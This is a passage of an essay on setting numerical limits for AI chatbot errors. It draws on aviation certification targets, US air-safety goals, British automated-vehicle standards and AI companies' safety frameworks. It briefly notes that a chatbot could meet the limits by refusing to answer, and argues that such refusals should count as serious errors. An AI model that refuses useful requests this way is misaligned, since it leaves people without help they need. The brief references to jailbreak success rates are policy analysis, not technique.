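A fixed target is easy to understand and hard for a company to weaken through negotiation. But it can be far too strict or too loose, because it ignores what the next improvement would cost. Of the five options, only a cap on total harm automatically requires a lower error rate as use grows, but it can also stop a good system from replacing a bad one.

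Regulators can combine methods, for example by setting a fixed ceiling and requiring companies to go below it where practicable.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. For large aircraft, each kind of failure that could be catastrophic should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from a former association of European regulators, explains where the number came from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours, were caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse.

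An engineer working on one system could not tell whether the whole aircraft would meet that target. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the wording that the training firm Sassofia (2024) reproduces, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the target equally among them:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to a single failure condition, and the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times looser. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just meeting its limit, it would have one system-related accident per million hours, ten times the target.

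The target also started as a human-made baseline, the record of earlier aircraft, which the regulators turned into a fixed rate. It therefore permits more accidents as flying increases.

The unit for the accident rate was also a choice. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people also express accident rates per flight or per departure, but argues that hours of exposure to risk relate best to our lives.

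Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called this an "inverse relationship between the probability and the severity" of a failure in its circular *AC 25.1309-1A*. Under the same circular, manufacturers demonstrate compliance mainly by analysis. Test flights would be impractical, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure.

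Analysis works when engineers can break a system into parts with known failure rates. If either of two independent pumps can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and a second model used as a backup may make the same mistakes as the first. AI companies could therefore adopt aviation's target failure rate much more easily than its method of proving that a system meets it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats structured arguments for a system's safety as something to work towards and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

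### How growing traffic led to a stricter target

In the 1990s, American aviation officials faced a dispute similar to the one over AI Overviews. The accident rate was low, but air traffic was growing quickly.

In its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security put the US rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1970 and then stayed flat for two decades. The commission warned that the same rate would mean more accidents as traffic grew. It cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

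Other forecasts were less dramatic but also predicted more accidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by the US government's audit office, estimated that fatal accidents in commercial aviation could rise to nine a year by 2007 if flying grew as expected and the accident rate did not improve. According to *Improving Air Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the FAA expected commercial aviation to grow by 37% between 1999 and 2007, and the public might not accept the extra accidents. The trade magazine ISHN describes an industry worried that a rising number of crashes would cause "undue public concern".

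In 1996, after two crashes that year, the transport secretary had called for zero accidents. The commission instead proposed cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. If traffic grew by 37% over that time, a 27% cut in the rate would be enough to keep the number of fatal accidents steady, and an 80% cut would reduce it by 73%.

For general aviation, which includes private flying, officials instead set a target count of no more than 350 fatal accidents in 2007. GAO called this a reduction of about 20%. The target was 8% below the average of 380 a year that GAO gave for an earlier period, and 28% below the 484 that GAO forecast if nothing improved. How ambitious a count target looks depends on the baseline it is compared with, just as a rate depends on its denominator.

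By the deadline in September 2007, the airlines' fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65%. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) judged that the industry "came close but fell short". That is generous, because a 65% fall leaves the rate 75% higher than the target of an 80% fall would have. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reports a change from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, a fall of about 56%. Fatal accidents are so rare that the choice of years can easily change the measured fall.

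Even so, the rate had been flat for 20 years and then fell by more than half in ten years. The target may not have caused the fall, since aircraft and navigation were improving anyway. But the episode shows that a regulator can use a forecast of the error count to decide how low the error rate needs to be.

### The same calculation for AI

Suppose society will tolerate at most B serious errors a year from AI systems, and people send those systems N queries. With an error rate of p, the expected count is N × p, so:

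p ≤ B/N

If B is 1,000, the highest acceptable rate falls quickly as use grows.

| Queries a year | Highest acceptable rate of serious errors | Tests without a serious error needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 936 billion | 1 in 936 million | 2.8 billion |

The bottom row uses ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, about 18 billion messages a week. At that scale, the limit is close to aviation's one in a billion, though it applies per message instead of per flight hour and covers all serious errors together. No company could show that it meets this limit by grading a random sample before release.

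A system whose error rate exactly meets the limit will still exceed the cap of 1,000 errors a year about half the time, because the number of errors varies by chance. If errors are independent, the expected count must be no more than about 950 for the actual count to stay within the cap in 95% of years. Correlated errors would require a much larger margin, since one faulty update could cause 1,000 errors in a day.

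An industry-wide cap on errors gives companies no reason to split their products, as long as each company gets a share in proportion to its use. If the industry handled 10 billion queries and was permitted 1,000 errors, a company with 4 billion queries could have 400 errors and a company with 100 million could have ten, so both would face the same limit of one error in 10 million queries. The regulator would recalculate this rate each year from total use, much as the American aviation targets took account of expected traffic.

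### A cap on net harm

The formula treats every additional query as a new risk, although many queries replace a worse source. A strict cap could therefore cause harm by limiting use of the AI.

A net cap limits only the errors the system adds:

N × (p − r × q) ≤ B

Here r is the share of queries that would otherwise have gone to another source, and q is that source's rate of serious errors on the same queries.

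Suppose a chatbot handles 10 billion queries a year and makes a serious error in one in a million. That is 10,000 serious errors a year, ten times a cap of 1,000. If other sources would have made a serious error in one in 200,000, whether the chatbot reduces the total number of serious errors depends on how many of its queries would otherwise have gone to those sources.

| Share that would have gone elsewhere | Errors avoided | Net change in serious errors |
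|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 more |
| 18% | 9,000 | 1,000 more |
| 40% | 20,000 | 10,000 fewer |

The chatbot meets the net cap if at least 18% of its queries replaced a query to another source. This assumes that people who would not have consulted another source would have come to no harm without the chatbot. Some of them would have ignored a dangerous symptom, and counting that harm would make the chatbot look better.

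Risk managers already use a similar idea. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere.

A net cap is fairer to a company whose product is useful, but it is much easier to manipulate. Nobody observes what users would have done without the chatbot, so a company could claim that most queries replaced a poor source. To check that claim, regulators would need experiments like the one in which Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from people's searches. A net cap can also hide new victims, because 10,000 errors avoided in one group can offset 10,000 added in another.

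### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human standard for driverless cars. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

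Before the Act, two law-reform bodies consulted on three possible standards for driverless cars: matching a competent and careful driver, matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and performing better overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. People who respond to a government consultation are not a random sample, so these percentages do not measure public opinion.

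Critics think the "careful and competent" standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired. Others doubt that vehicles could meet it or that it would reduce collisions, and many ask what the phrase means. The government replies that the standard is already higher than the average driver, who may be drunk or distracted, and that nobody has defined a measurable higher one. It also argues that a stricter rule than the one planned internationally would delay cars that might save lives.

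That last argument depends on the cars being much safer than the drivers they replace. If they are only slightly safer, a year's delay does little harm, and it might be better to use that time to improve them.

The British government considered and rejected a numerical standard for self-driving cars, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the near future, crash risk varies by type of road, and some police data are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether a car should be allowed on the road. Its draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. An examiner can test behaviour before a car has driven millions of miles, but good behaviour in a test does not guarantee a low crash rate.

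The safety charity RoSPA warned in an earlier response that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, because people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The draft partly deals with this by requiring any human comparison to come from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. It also says the cars should not cause a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

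Britain also has a target for the whole road system, based on a count of casualties. The government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035 than in 2022 to 2024, whatever happens to traffic. This target is already government policy, but the principles for approving vehicles, which set a standard for behaviour, are still a draft. The consultation on them closed in September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says they will go to Parliament in 2027.

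### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises several. In a 2019 study by Nees, most people rated their own driving as above average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver may not impress them. A 2020 experiment found that people wanted AI drivers to be substantially safer than human ones before accepting them.

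Most drivers can be safer than average if a few very bad ones cause many of the crashes, although many who believe they are safer than average probably overestimate themselves. Suppose nine of ten drivers each have one crash in 20 years and the tenth has 11. The average is two crashes, so nine of the ten drivers have half the average rate. A driverless car that is 20% safer than average would have 1.6 crashes, 60% more than each of those nine drivers, so they would be right to refuse it. A car with 82% fewer crashes than average, the reduction Waymo reports for injuries, would have 0.36 crashes and be safer than all ten drivers.

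People's answers also depend on what they understand. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes six public workshops that the British government held on its "careful and competent" standard. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they learned that it was stricter than average driving. They found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

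People risk nothing by answering a survey, but they take on a real risk when they turn down a safer car. Surveys are therefore better evidence of what will win public trust than of which limit would save the most lives. Trust still matters, because safer cars prevent crashes only if people ride in them.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers' published safety frameworks concern catastrophes, and mostly describe dangerous capabilities instead of limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

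No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. None documented how it had chosen that tolerance, and almost none had sought outside guidance or public input. Several did define the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI, for example, mentioned more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But a death toll defines a catastrophe without setting an acceptable probability for it, so the definition does not distinguish a one in ten chance of that many deaths from a one in a million chance.

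The companies' safeguards had no measurable limits either. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules succeed. They found no similar limit in any framework.

Companies have revised their frameworks since then. Under OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some of these risks and sorts models into tiers by capability. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no number for those levels. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before release. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026.

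Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the net-benefit method. The company promises to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed the company to keep those risks acceptable and to pause if it could not. Anthropic changed this in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

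The new policy lets Anthropic argue that its own models add little to the risk other companies already create, provided that it also reports the total risk and gets approval from its board and an oversight trust. Like the net cap, this argument compares risk with a counterfactual, and the risks can add up when several companies use it. If ten companies each add a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and each calls that small, together they create a yearly chance of about one in 100. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

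Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold can identify a model that needs stronger protection, but the remaining risk also depends on how many people try to misuse it and how often the safeguards fail. They add that companies apply their thresholds differently and often leave out a safety margin.

None of these documents sets a maximum rate or count for ordinary chatbot errors, such as a wrong dose or an invented court case. These errors are much easier to measure than catastrophes, so a company could publish a limit for them with far less guesswork.

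### A proposal with three limits

A regulator could adapt aviation's principle that worse failures must be rarer, and set a limit for each level of severity in the unit that suits it. The numbers are illustrative, for AI systems that together give 10 billion answers a year.

| Severity | Example | Limit | Equivalent rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Wrong opening year for a museum | 2% of answers | 1 in 50 |
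| Serious | Wrong dose that puts someone in hospital | 1,000 a year | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Help with an attack that kills more than 50 people | A 1 in 10,000 chance of any in a year | 1 in 100 trillion |

If use doubled, the limit for trivial errors would stay at 2%, but the limit for serious errors would fall to one in 20 million and the limit for catastrophic errors to one in 200 trillion.

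The limit on trivial errors is a rate, because rates can be compared and do not penalise growth in use. Graders could estimate the rate to within half a percentage point by checking about 3,000 randomly chosen answers.

The limit on serious errors is a count because hospitals and victims have to deal with each one. The regulator could allow a company to exceed its share if good experiments showed that its product reduced serious errors overall. Checking compliance with a random sample of all answers would take 30 million answers, but serious errors are concentrated in a few subjects. If nearly all of them occur in 100 million answers about health, the limit within that group is one in 100,000. Grading 300,000 of those answers without finding a serious error would then be enough to show compliance. AI could grade most of the answers, with clinicians checking a sample of the grades.

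No sample could confirm that a company meets the catastrophic limit, so the company would have to argue from its safeguards, as aircraft engineers do. Suppose people make 1 million dangerous requests a year. The model complies with one in 1,000, a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of those replies, and one in 10,000 people who get through carries out an attack. Multiplying these figures gives a one in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, which is equal to the limit.

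But the calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. If a trick that fools the model also gets past the filter half the time, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 20. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence of how often the safeguards fail together, and test them against the same attacks.

Companies would have reasons to call serious errors trivial, so someone independent should classify the errors. A chatbot could also meet all three limits by refusing to answer. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so a refusal that leaves someone without urgent medical advice should count as a serious error.

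The 2% limit would still permit 200 million trivial errors a year. A regulator who thinks that small harms add up could impose an ALARP duty below the limit, so that companies still had to prevent trivial errors when doing so was cheap.

### Who should set the limits

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the FAA sets a limit on how often catastrophic accidents may occur, and companies have to meet it. AI companies currently set their own limits. They know their systems best and can change a policy in weeks, but they also profit from a loose limit. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

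A legislature should decide how many serious errors to tolerate, because that is a question of values. It should consult the public first, as Britain did on a small scale with its workshops. Converting that number into a yearly rate is a technical job, which could go to a regulator with access to usage data. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to comply.

A legislature also has to decide whether it matters who bears the risk. A person who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to use it and gets some of the benefit. A pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a driverless car, and the Munich publishers never asked Google to describe their business. This lack of consent is a reason to set stricter limits on harm to bystanders. Even users may not have meaningfully consented, since few know a chatbot's error rate and Google shows Overviews to people who only wanted links.

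But bystanders do not always object more. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* describes a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists already bear the risk of other people's driving without having chosen it.

Risk can also be very unequal among users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and stays within its cap of 1,000 serious errors a year, but half of the errors affect 1 million people who write in a language it handles badly. Each of them has a yearly risk of one in 2,000, while everyone else's is about one in 198,000. A cap on the total would not reveal the difference. A rule that no large group may face a yearly risk above, say, one in 20,000 would force the company to improve the chatbot's answers in that language or warn those users that the answers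 are unreliable.
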